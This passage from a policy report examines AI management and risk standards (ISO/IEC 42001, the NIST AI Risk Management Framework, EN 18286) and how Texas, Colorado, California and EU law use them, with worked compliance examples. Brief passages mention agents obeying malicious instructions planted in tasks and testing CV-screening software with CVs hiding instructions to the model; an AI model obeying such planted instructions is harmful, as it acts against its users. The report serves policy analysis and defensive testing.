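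None of these studies was a randomised experiment, and companies that choose certification may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. Still, the studies are good evidence that management system standards are more than paperwork. Comparing the two Toffel studies also suggests that certification helps most with the harm the standard targets. Injuries fell at companies certified to OHSAS 18001, which targets injuries, while the cost of injuries did not change at those certified to ISO 9001, which targets quality. Under ISO/IEC 42001 each organisation sets its own AI objectives, so one company may aim to reduce harm to the public and another mainly to keep its service running.

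A 20% improvement is also less likely with AI because the harm is harder to see than in factory work. An injured worker is on the employer's premises, and American law requires many employers to log the injury. The firm that wrote the ranking software doesn't know the applicants the software wrongly rejects, and they may not know that software was involved. This makes the harm hard for managers to reduce and for researchers to measure. Researchers would also have a small sample, because only a few hundred organisations are certified.

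The way companies pay for audits may weaken the effect further. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required pollution audits. In the control group, plants chose and paid their own auditors, as usual. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the legal limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

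A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays its certifier, as the plants in the control group did with their auditors. However, those auditors measured smoke and waste water, not management systems, and accreditation bodies supervise AI certifiers, which may prevent the worst abuses.

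## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: voluntary guidance written into American state law

A company that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 can hire an auditor and earn a certificate. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers much of the same material, but NIST does not certify anyone for following it. The framework has gained legal weight mainly through state legislatures, which have written it into statutes as a measure of good conduct.

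NIST is a research and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. Congress ordered the framework in the same 2020 statute that borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system. NIST worked on it for 18 months, took comments from more than 240 organisations and published it on 26 January 2023.

### Four functions and a profile

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central chapter of the framework, divides the management of AI risk into four functions:

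- **Govern:** set policies, name the people responsible, train staff, keep an inventory of AI systems and plan how to retire them.
- **Map:** describe what a system is for, who will use it, whom it could harm and how much risk the organisation will tolerate.
- **Measure:** test the system before release and regularly afterwards, and document the methods and results.
- **Manage:** rank the risks, decide what to do about each, and respond when something goes wrong.

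The functions break down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome in a sentence or two, such as staff having documented who is responsible for what. NIST says the list is not a checklist and that some organisations may choose to apply only part of it.

A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting or technology, according to the NIST text reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024. It lists 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions to address them. The risks include confident false statements by a model, help with chemical or biological weapons, harmful bias and environmental damage.

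### What would satisfy one "measure" subcategory

Under Measure 2.6, an organisation should have "demonstrated" before deployment that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system can fail safely when it operates beyond its knowledge limits.

Suppose a chain of pharmacies wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about doses. Under the map function, it has already written down its tolerance, which is fewer than one dangerous answer per 1,000 questions. Its pharmacists put 3,000 realistic questions to the chatbot and find no dangerous answers. The true rate could still be above zero. With 95% confidence, its upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a run of 3,000 safe answers would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

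$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

The exact figure is just under 0.1%, so the chain has met its tolerance. A flawless test on 500 questions would not have been enough, because it would only have shown a rate below about 0.6%.

For the rest of the subcategory, the chain could record how often the chatbot refers customers to a pharmacist when they mention a medicine missing from its database. It could also run a drill to time how quickly staff can switch the chatbot off. If a pharmacist who did not help build the chatbot reviews the file, the chain also has evidence for Measure 1.3, on independent assessment.

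The file therefore contains test results for the system itself. But, as under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation sets its own pass mark, and nobody checks the file unless a customer, regulator or court demands it.

### The wording of the Texas defence

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits a short list of practices, including developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these prohibitions. According to *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026), the original bill of December 2024 was broader and required impact assessments and bias tests. Its sponsor replaced it after industry objected.

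The legal defence is in section 552.105(e) of the state's business code, published in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025). A defendant "may not be found liable" if it "discovers a violation of this chapter through" one of these routes:

1. feedback from a developer, a deployer or another person who believes a violation has occurred;
2. testing, including attacks by red-teamers;
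3. following guidelines set by state agencies;
4. "an internal review process", if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework" for AI.

Lawyers disagree about the fourth route. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, a company must both comply with a framework and have found the violation through its own review. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* presents compliance alone as a defence. The grammar favours the first reading, because the second leaves the words "an internal review process" with no function. Driscoll links the framework to a presumption that the company took reasonable care, but the statute gives that presumption to every defendant.

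If Shook, Hardy & Bacon are right, a company that finds a violation through red-teaming has a defence even if it has never used the NIST framework, so the framework matters less than headlines about a "NIST safe harbor" imply.

The Texas law also differs from those that copied the OECD's definition because it refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile. When NIST revises the profile, the legal test in Texas changes without a vote by the state legislature.

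### An accused company

An invented case shows how the defence might work. A firm sells software that ranks job applicants using a language model. To please a customer who wants younger staff, a product manager secretly adds an instruction to mark down anyone who left school before 1990. In March, the firm finds the instruction during its quarterly review, and engineers remove it. In May, a rejected applicant complains through the attorney general's website.

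The attorney general can then demand records on matters including the type of training data, the metrics the firm uses to evaluate performance, known limitations and the safeguards in place after release. If he concludes that the firm broke the law, he must notify it and wait 60 days before suing. He cannot sue if, within that time, the firm fixes the violation, documents how it did so and changes its policies to prevent another.

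The defence therefore matters only if the cure fails. Suppose one customer is still running the old version in August, and the attorney general sues. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it does not, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. On the stricter reading, the firm would probably have to prove the following:

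| What the firm must show | Records that would help | What the court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| It discovered the violation | The dated March report; the software's version history | Whether discovery is enough if the firm did not fully remove the instruction |
| An internal review process found it | The review schedule and earlier reports | Whether an occasional search by one engineer would count as a "process" |
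| It used the right framework | A table matching its practices to the NIST profile, or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Which version applies if NIST revised the profile after the violation |
| It substantially complied | Bias tests, risk tolerances, release approvals, and reasons for any actions it left out | How much is "substantially", and on what date |

The chapter does not define "substantially complies". It would make more sense for a judge to focus on the actions relevant to the violation than to count how many of the profile's suggested actions the firm took, since a firm could take 190 of them and never test for bias. Even then, the attorney general could argue that the controls were weak because one manager could add the instruction unseen, and the firm could reply that its review caught him.

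The requirement of intent narrows the defence further. In Texas, a worse outcome for one group is not enough to prove intent to discriminate, so a firm whose software disadvantages older applicants by accident does not need the defence. If a firm's directors planned the discrimination, the firm would struggle to claim that it had discovered it. The defence is most useful to a company when one employee intended to discriminate and the others did not know. It applies only to actions under this statute, so the rejected applicant could still sue under federal age discrimination law.

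### Enforcement so far

By early June 2026, according to Driscoll, Texas had not sued anyone or collected any penalties under the act. The advisory council that the act created had issued no guidance. No court appears to have interpreted the defence.

The attorney general, Ken Paxton, has relied on older consumer law instead. On 23 October 2026, while running for the US Senate, he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a district court in Collin County. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports his allegation that ChatGPT has harmed Texans, including vulnerable people it encouraged towards suicide. He is suing under the state's law against deceptive trade practices, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026). The defence in the AI act does not cover that law, so OpenAI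 cannot escape liability by proving that it follows the NIST profile.

Texas has also asked the court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without the approval of a court-appointed evaluator. If granted, this would be a far stronger check than anything in the NIST framework. In a 2024 settlement under the same consumer law, Pieces Technologies, which sells AI to hospitals, agreed to disclose its accuracy metrics and the method behind them. The Texas AI act has not yet produced a specific demand for evidence like this.

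### Colorado's repeal

Colorado's legislature originally gave the framework a larger role. Its AI act of May 2024 required companies that use high-risk AI, for instance in hiring or lending, to run a risk management programme, and it named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as standards for judging that programme. It also offered a defence to companies that found a violation, fixed it and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. The Texas clause looks like a loose copy that doesn't require companies to fix the violations they find.

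The Colorado act never took effect. Legislators delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler recounts. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court in April, and Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department was also litigating against it. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's move to delay its own AI Act.

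The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mentions neither NIST nor ISO and drops the duty to manage risk. The developer of the ranking software would have to tell employers about its intended uses, the categories of its training data and its known limitations. An employer that used it to reject someone would have to explain the software's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. Both must keep records for three years, but neither has to test the software.

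Companies may still have a reason to follow the framework. In discrimination cases, Colorado courts will divide fault between the developer and the employer, and the new law voids contract clauses that shift this liability from one to the other. A developer with good bias tests will be better able to argue that the fault lies with the employer. The tests would only be evidence, since the law contains no defence for following a framework.

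The new law should take effect on 1 January 2027, a date Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed on 20 November in *A view from DC*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it, and Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suit had put enforcement on hold. The state has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this promise does not bind the attorney general and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

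Enforcement will probably be light. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs two-fifths of a full-time post. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the department filed and how many companies failed to cure their violations.

### California's duty to explain the use of standards

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes, among other things, how the developer approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

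SB 53 names no standard and gives developers no legal defence for following one. But a developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer writes in its framework that independent experts will assess every new model, in line with Measure 1.3, it turns NIST's suggestion into an obligation for itself. However, this gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

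### Federal policy since 2025

President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the NIST framework remained in place because it did not depend on that order. In June the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The following month, the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

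NIST now says on its website that it is revising the framework. The changes could affect a category on workforce diversity and Measure 2.12, which covers the environmental impact of AI. If NIST makes similar cuts to the generative AI profile, a company in Texas will have less to comply with, and the White House will in effect have changed a legal defence under Texas law.

CAISI and NIST have meanwhile moved towards measurement and security. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, were on average 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks when built on DeepSeek's most secure model as when built on leading American models. In February 2026 it began an initiative on standards for agents. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), NIST's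 new platform will grade models in selected areas on data that only NIST holds, which should make it harder for developers to train a model on the test. In November NIST (2026) published draft terminology for attacks on agents and ways to limit them, with comments open until 18 December. Such work could eventually supply the test methods that the "measure" function does not specify.

The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 a budget bill in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them. Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas act while that bill was pending, and his office cited uncertainty about federal law as a reason. The Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Driscoll, the task force's targets include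 laws that require bias testing. Driscoll thinks the Texas act is safer from challenge because it prohibits conduct and prescribes no process. Federal pressure therefore falls harder on states that demand evidence from companies than on states that only reward companies for following a framework.

### Use abroad

Governments elsewhere have used the framework without giving it the same legal role. Japan's AI Safety Institute translated it into Japanese, and in 2024 Japan and the United States published crosswalks between the framework and Japan's guidelines for business. Singapore also has a crosswalk to the framework. Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024 draws on both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

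Private organisations also produce crosswalks, which can show how imperfect the matches are. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) grades each link between the NIST text and the Secure Controls Framework's own controls. It places the first "govern" category wholly within one control, but only partly overlapping with two others. A company that meets one framework may therefore have gaps under another, even where a crosswalk connects them. Translations and crosswalks are evidence that people abroad can use the framework easily, but they do not show how many companies there have changed their testing because of it.

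### A flexible text as a legal test

NIST wrote the framework for organisations that want to improve, and its slide deck *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* describes the framework as "flexibly applied". Critics of the Texas approach can reasonably object that a company cannot comply, even substantially, with a text that contains no requirements. Two firms could apply different subcategories and both claim the defence.

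The framework's structure makes this worse because several "measure" subcategories cover only risks "as identified in the map function". If a company overlooks a risk, those subcategories don't require it to measure that risk. Saeri and colleagues found that even companies in sectors that experts judged extremely vulnerable to a particular AI risk usually did not acknowledge it in public. These companies may know more than they publish, but the finding gives little reason to trust each company to identify its own risks.

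Supporters can point out that courts routinely apply flexible legal tests, such as reasonable care, without a checklist. A rigid list of AI tests would also go out of date quickly. There is a precedent in cybersecurity law. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence in data breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as one from NIST.

The comparison with reasonable care is imperfect because a company can follow accepted practice and still lose a negligence case, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, whereas in Texas substantial compliance can decide whether it escapes liability altogether. That makes a lot depend on an undefined phrase. Legislators could keep the flexibility and reduce the risk by letting compliance lower the penalty instead of removing liability. They could also name the subcategories that matter for each prohibition, such as Measure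 2.11, on bias, for the prohibition on discrimination, and require the company to have fixed any problems it found.

Until a court rules, the list of records that the attorney general can demand is a more practical guide for companies in Texas, and Driscoll advises them to organise their files around it. The list includes performance metrics and known limitations, and a company can more easily tell whether it has those than whether it "substantially complies".

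## EN 18286 and the European standards behind the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, providers that follow a harmonised standard cited by the European Commission are presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. This is firmer protection than in Texas, where a company that follows the NIST framework will learn only in court how much protection it has. The Commission cited the first standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, in October 2026, eighteen months after the original deadline. By then, lawmakers had postponed the duties that the standard helps providers meet.

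### How a legal requirement becomes a standard

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set requirements for the high-risk AI system itself, covering risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, lists what that system must include, such as procedures for design, testing and data management, monitoring of products after sale, and a way to report serious incidents.

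The European Commission and the standards bodies turn these requirements into standards in five stages:

1. **Request:** The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard. Its request to CEN and CENELEC covers ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment.
2. **Drafting:** JTC 21, a joint committee that the two bodies set up in June 2021, writes the text. Experts from companies, universities and civil society join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings to catch problems early but do not draft.
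3. **Comment and vote:** National standards bodies have 12 weeks to comment and vote on the draft. The committee revises it, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote.
4. **Assessment:** The Commission checks the published standard against the Act.
5. **Citation:** If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

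An annex to each cited standard matches its clauses to the Act's articles, so a provider can see which articles the presumption of conformity covers. EN 18286 covers Article 17, but a lawyer could question whether the presumption extends to that article. The European Commission's revised request describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, and Adam Leon Smith wrote only that the standard would "hopefully" confer one for Article 17. An amendment of July 2026 supports including Article 17, because it refers to a presumption of conformity with providers' obligations as well as with the requirements for systems. Authorities will probably accept this reading, but no court has had reason to rule on it.

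### When a provider needs an outside assessor

A provider that does not use EN 18286 still has to meet every part of Article 17 and must use its own documents to convince an inspector that it does. It could start from ISO/IEC 42001 and fill the gaps, or design its own system. The Commission can also write common specifications if the standards bodies are late, and these give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard.

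For most high-risk uses, no outside body has to check the system before sale, whether or not the provider follows a standard. Providers of software for recruitment, credit scoring or exam marking assess their own compliance, sign a declaration and add the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. In ISO/IEC terms, this is a first-party assessment.

Among the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. Their providers must use one unless they fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications for Articles 9 to 15. Applying EN 18286 does not remove this requirement because it covers Article 17. If the remaining standards are still missing when the duties begin, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body.

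AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure in those laws, which often involves an independent assessor called a notified body. Some of these laws let manufacturers skip the outside check if they apply harmonised standards. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), manufacturers of products containing high-risk AI keep that option only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all of Articles 9 to 15. For these manufacturers, a harmonised standard can therefore remove the independent assessor as well as shift the burden of proof, which makes the quality of the standard more important.

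The EU AI Act does not require a third-party assessment for a recruitment tool, or for deployers generally, but companies that sell assessments sometimes overstate the need for them. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a presentation for the certifier BSI, states that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will have to undergo one.

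### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act's final text appeared in the Official Journal. It gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

Work on EN 18286 may have started late partly because European bodies prefer to adopt international standards where they can, and ISO and the IEC had published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. But in May 2024 the Commission's AI Office indicated that the ISO text did not fully match the Act. JTC 21 approved work on a separate European standard only in October 2024, six months before the first deadline. The draft went out for comment on 30 October 2025, the day CEN and CENELEC announced measures to speed up publication,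 as Prickett reported in Compliance Week.

By then the high-risk duties were less than a year away, since the Act was due to apply them to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed to make the start depend on the standards. Once they were available, a transition period would begin, and the duties would apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest to the uses in Annex III, as the leasing industry association Leaseurope describes the plan. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead:

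| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. In its preamble, the European Parliament and Council attribute the postponement to the late standards, along with missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities, and conclude that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. Fixed dates let companies plan, but the duties will now apply even if the standards are late again.

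The postponement is hard to reconcile with the idea that harmonised standards are voluntary. Legislators are supposed to write essential requirements that authorities can assess without a standard, and the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 acknowledges this. Yet the lack of standards helped to delay a binding law by sixteen months. During that time, people wrongly rejected by recruitment software will have to rely on older laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

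A provider that lawfully puts a type of system on the market before the new date can keep selling that type without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to release a product in November 2027 and then leave its design unchanged. The exemption should matter less for software based on language models, which providers update often, than for AI inside machines with long production runs. Its effect will depend largely on which updates authorities treat as significant.

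### Which standards are still missing

The final steps for EN 18286 took only about four months. The national bodies' vote closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication on 30 July. The Commission cited the standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. A week later, the Parliament's researchers recorded that all the other requested standards were still under development.

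Danish Standards, the national body that runs JTC 21's secretariat, gives the most detailed account of those drafts in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The table shows the drafts' status on 10 July 2026.

| Subject | Articles of the Act | Draft | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Open for comment until 30 July |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284 | With the Commission; public comment planned for September |
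| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | With the Commission; public comment planned for September |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | prEN 18229-1 | Open for comment until 20 August |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | In development; Danish Standards gave no dates |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Open for comment until 30 July |

EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the start of public comment to citation. If the drafts on data and bias opened for public comment in September 2026 as planned and take equally long, the Commission will cite them in about August or September 2027. Providers would then have roughly three months to apply them before the duties begin. They can prepare from the drafts, but a late change could force them to repeat tests.

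The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to request more standards that help manufacturers meet both the AI Act and the laws covering their products, so that a maker of medical devices, for example, does not have to produce the same evidence twice. By October, the Commission had requested no standards for general-purpose models and relied on a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

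### What EN 18286 requires

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for EN 18286, reproduces much of the October 2025 draft. The final text numbers some clauses differently, but in July 2026 BSI's auditors described the same structure and central definitions.

The provider first decides which AI systems its quality management will cover and lists the legal requirements for each. It then writes a compliance strategy. For every requirement in Articles 9 to 15, it must choose cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards, its own technical solution or a combination of these, and document the choice. The draft gives the example of a fall detector manufacturer that bases its own solution on a detailed risk assessment of that use.

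Further clauses cover the product's whole life. The provider specifies what each system must do, verifies that it does so and controls the data, the suppliers and any later changes. After sale, it monitors the system, handles complaints and reports serious incidents to the authorities. Senior managers have to assign responsibilities, make sure staff are competent and review whether the arrangements work.

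Under the Act's definition, which the draft repeats, a serious incident can be a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, even if nobody is physically injured. A recruitment tool that unlawfully discriminates could therefore cause a reportable incident without any visible accident.

The standard gives more detail on rights in its definition of verification. A provider can check its measures against risks to rights by consulting the people the system may affect, or organisations that represent them. It can also test the system in real conditions, ask independent experts to review it or consult the public bodies that enforce rights. The standard lists these methods as options and sets no fixed minimum, so a provider might choose the cheapest.

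### Whose risks the provider manages

Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 as high for leadership, planning, staff, records and internal review, so a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has already done much of the work in those areas. They find the least overlap in the controls for individual products, and nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that corresponds to a strategy for complying with the Act, reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities.

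The more fundamental difference is how the two standards define risk. ISO/IEC 42001 treats it as uncertainty about whether the organisation will meet its own objectives. EN 18286 defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, where harm means injury to people's health, interference with their rights, or damage to property or the environment. For a recruitment firm, a lawsuit is a risk under the ISO standard, whereas under the European one the risk is that a qualified applicant misses out on a job, whether or not she sues.

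| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An organisation's management of AI | A provider's management of a defined set of AI systems |
| Risk | Effect of uncertainty on the organisation's objectives | Probability and severity of harm |
| People affected | A separate impact assessment, which the risk assessment takes into account | Part of the definition of risk |
| Aim | Objectives that the organisation sets | Compliance with the AI Act |
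| Choice of controls | The organisation selects them and gives reasons | No free selection from a list |
| Effect under the AI Act | No presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity for quality management |

ISO/IEC 42001 gives a company more room than the European standards do to argue that a control is unnecessary for its objectives. Adam Leon Smith explains that a harmonised standard cannot leave such decisions to the provider, because authorities could not presume compliance with a text that let each provider choose its own requirements. How well applicants are protected also depends on the company, which may use the ISO impact assessment conscientiously or fill in the European documents without much thought.

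EN 18286 also defines "quality" as meeting legal requirements, whereas ISO 9001 includes customers' expectations. Under EN 18286, software that unlawfully cuts 10,000 job applications to 20 in a minute is of poor quality, even if the employer is delighted with it. But this definition makes the standard's protection depend on the Act, which sets no maximum error rate. EN 18286 applies to every sector and does not set one either.

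### A file for CV-screening software

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. A hypothetical firm selling such software would have to assemble a technical file and keep quality management records. The table shows which parts of these a cited standard covered in late October 2026.

| Evidence | What the firm might show | Cited standard |
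|---|---|---|
| Compliance strategy | A list of the legal requirements and how the firm meets each | EN 18286 |
| Responsibilities | The director who approves releases; staff training records | EN 18286 |
| Changes | Version history; a rule for deciding when an update needs a new assessment | EN 18286 |
| Monitoring after sale | Monthly checks on rejections; instructions for reporting an incident | EN 18286 |
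| Risk analysis | Possible harm to older applicants and people with career breaks | None |
| Data | The source of 50,000 past hiring decisions; groups with too few examples | EN 18286 for procedures; none for data quality or bias |
| Logs | The score and software version for every application | None |
| Instructions and oversight | Known limitations; a screen on which recruiters can reverse a rejection | None |
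| Accuracy | 80 wrongful rejections among 2,000 qualified applicants | None |
| Cybersecurity | Tests with CVs that contain hidden instructions to the model | None |

EN 18286 covers most of the evidence of a firm's processes, but there is still no standard for evidence of how well its software works. The firm must produce that second kind of evidence anyway, so it has to choose its own methods, explain them, and defend them if an inspector disagrees.

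The bias test shows how much this leaves open. The overall rate of wrongful rejection is 4%. If half of the 2,000 qualified applicants were women and the software rejected 55 of them but only 25 of the men, the firm could compare the two groups in at least two ways. It could take the share of qualified women who passed the screening and divide it by the share of men:

$$\frac{945/1000}{975/1000} \approx 0.97.$$

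By this measure women did 97% as well as men, which sounds harmless. Or it could compare the wrongful rejections:

$$\frac{55/1000}{25/1000} = 2.2.$$

By this measure, a qualified woman was more than twice as likely as a qualified man to lose her chance through an error. Both figures come from the same test. EN 18286 requires the firm to have and document a testing procedure, so an inspector could find out who chose the measure and why. The standard doesn't specify which measure the firm should use or what difference is too large. A standard on bias could at least require providers to report both figures.

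Once the file is complete, the firm assesses itself and signs the declaration. If an inspector later doubts the firm's quality management, the inspector would have to show where it falls short, because the firm has a presumption of conformity. The firm cannot rely on that presumption if the inspector doubts the 4% figure or the bias test.

### Cost and access

Complying with the standards will probably cost small companies more, relative to their size, than large ones, because much of the work is the same regardless of size. A start-up that cannot spare anyone for JTC 21's meetings may also learn what the standards will require later than companies that attend.

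Buying the documents is a small part of that cost. The German standards body DIN (2026) sells the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. At the same price, EN 18286 and the six drafts on risk, data, bias, logging, accuracy and cybersecurity would cost about €1,050. That is much less than an engineer's monthly salary, and the staff time needed to apply them would cost far more. The price is a greater obstacle for a rejected applicant or a small campaign group that wants to know what the firm's declaration means.

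The 2026 regulation reduces the burden on smaller providers. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. The regulation also extends a simpler way of meeting the quality management duty from the very smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones. Providers must still reach the level of protection that the Act requires.

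### Why a provider outside Europe might follow the standard

An American or Indian company that sells CV-screening software in the EU has to ensure that product complies with the Act. The draft of EN 18286 explicitly addresses such companies, as well as those that plan to enter the European market. The presumption of conformity is as useful to them as to a provider in Paris, and may be more useful if they know little about European inspectors.

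The standard also reaches beyond the EU because CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, seven of them outside it: Iceland, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Members must adopt each European standard as a national standard without changing it. British companies can already buy the text as BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026). Adopting the standard does not bring the AI Act into British law, so a company that sells only in Britain gains no presumption of conformity from following it. A British hospital or bank could still ask for it in a contract.

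It is harder to predict how far a foreign provider will apply the standard beyond its European products. Training and internal reporting usually cover a whole company, and running two systems for approving releases would be awkward. But EN 18286 lets a provider limit the scope to particular AI systems, so a company with a separate European version of its recruitment software could apply the standard to that version alone.

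Providers of AI that is not high-risk have less reason to adopt EN 18286. Naderi and colleagues judged about 47% of its clauses fully usable by such providers and 37% usable with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16%, including the strategy for regulatory compliance, would have little or no content. Although their company sells certificates, they warn that a certificate could then mean almost nothing, because the standard defines quality as compliance with duties that these providers do not have. ISO/IEC 42001 will probably remain more attractive to a provider with customers on several continents and few high-risk products in Europe.

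### Can engineers decide how much risk to rights is acceptable?

The Act requires providers to reduce risks until what remains is acceptable, and JTC 21 is writing the standard for how to do this. The method comes from product safety, where engineers can estimate how often a saw's guard will fail and how badly the saw could injure someone, then decide whether the guard is good enough. EN 18286 applies the same combination of probability and severity to fundamental rights, but its measure of severity includes how many people are harmed, whether the harm can be undone, and whether children or other vulnerable people are at particular risk.

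Many lawyers would object that violations of rights can't be treated like the risk of injury from a machine. A woman rejected by the software because of her sex has suffered discrimination, even if this happens to only one applicant in 10,000. The committee's experts also have no democratic mandate to decide how many such cases society should tolerate. Seventeen outside organisations, including trade unions and equality bodies, can comment on the drafts but can't vote on them. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) adds to doubts about whether outsiders can see how the committee reaches its decisions.

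If the standards leave out risk levels, someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Every method of choosing among thousands of job applicants makes mistakes, including having tired recruiters read the applications. If neither the law nor a standard limits those mistakes, the provider of the hiring software sets the limit, and it earns money from releasing the software. A committee that has to reach consensus in front of unions and Commission officials is likely to be stricter than a company deciding alone.

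The committee's engineers are well placed to decide how large a sample a bias test needs, which error rates a provider must report for each group and how to consult applicants. Legislators, equality authorities and courts are accountable, so they should decide how large a gap between women and men is tolerable. The Commission could set such limits for particular uses through common specifications, which it adopts under the supervision of the member states. It would then have to defend those limits in public, which may be why it prefers to wait for the standards bodies.

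Even if a cited standard set a numerical limit, meeting it would not settle whether the software is lawful. The presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act and can be rebutted, and discrimination law still applies. A qualified woman whom the software rejected could still sue the employer and use the ratio of 2.2 as evidence, but she would first have to learn that the test existed.

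## The complaint over who writes Europe's AI standards

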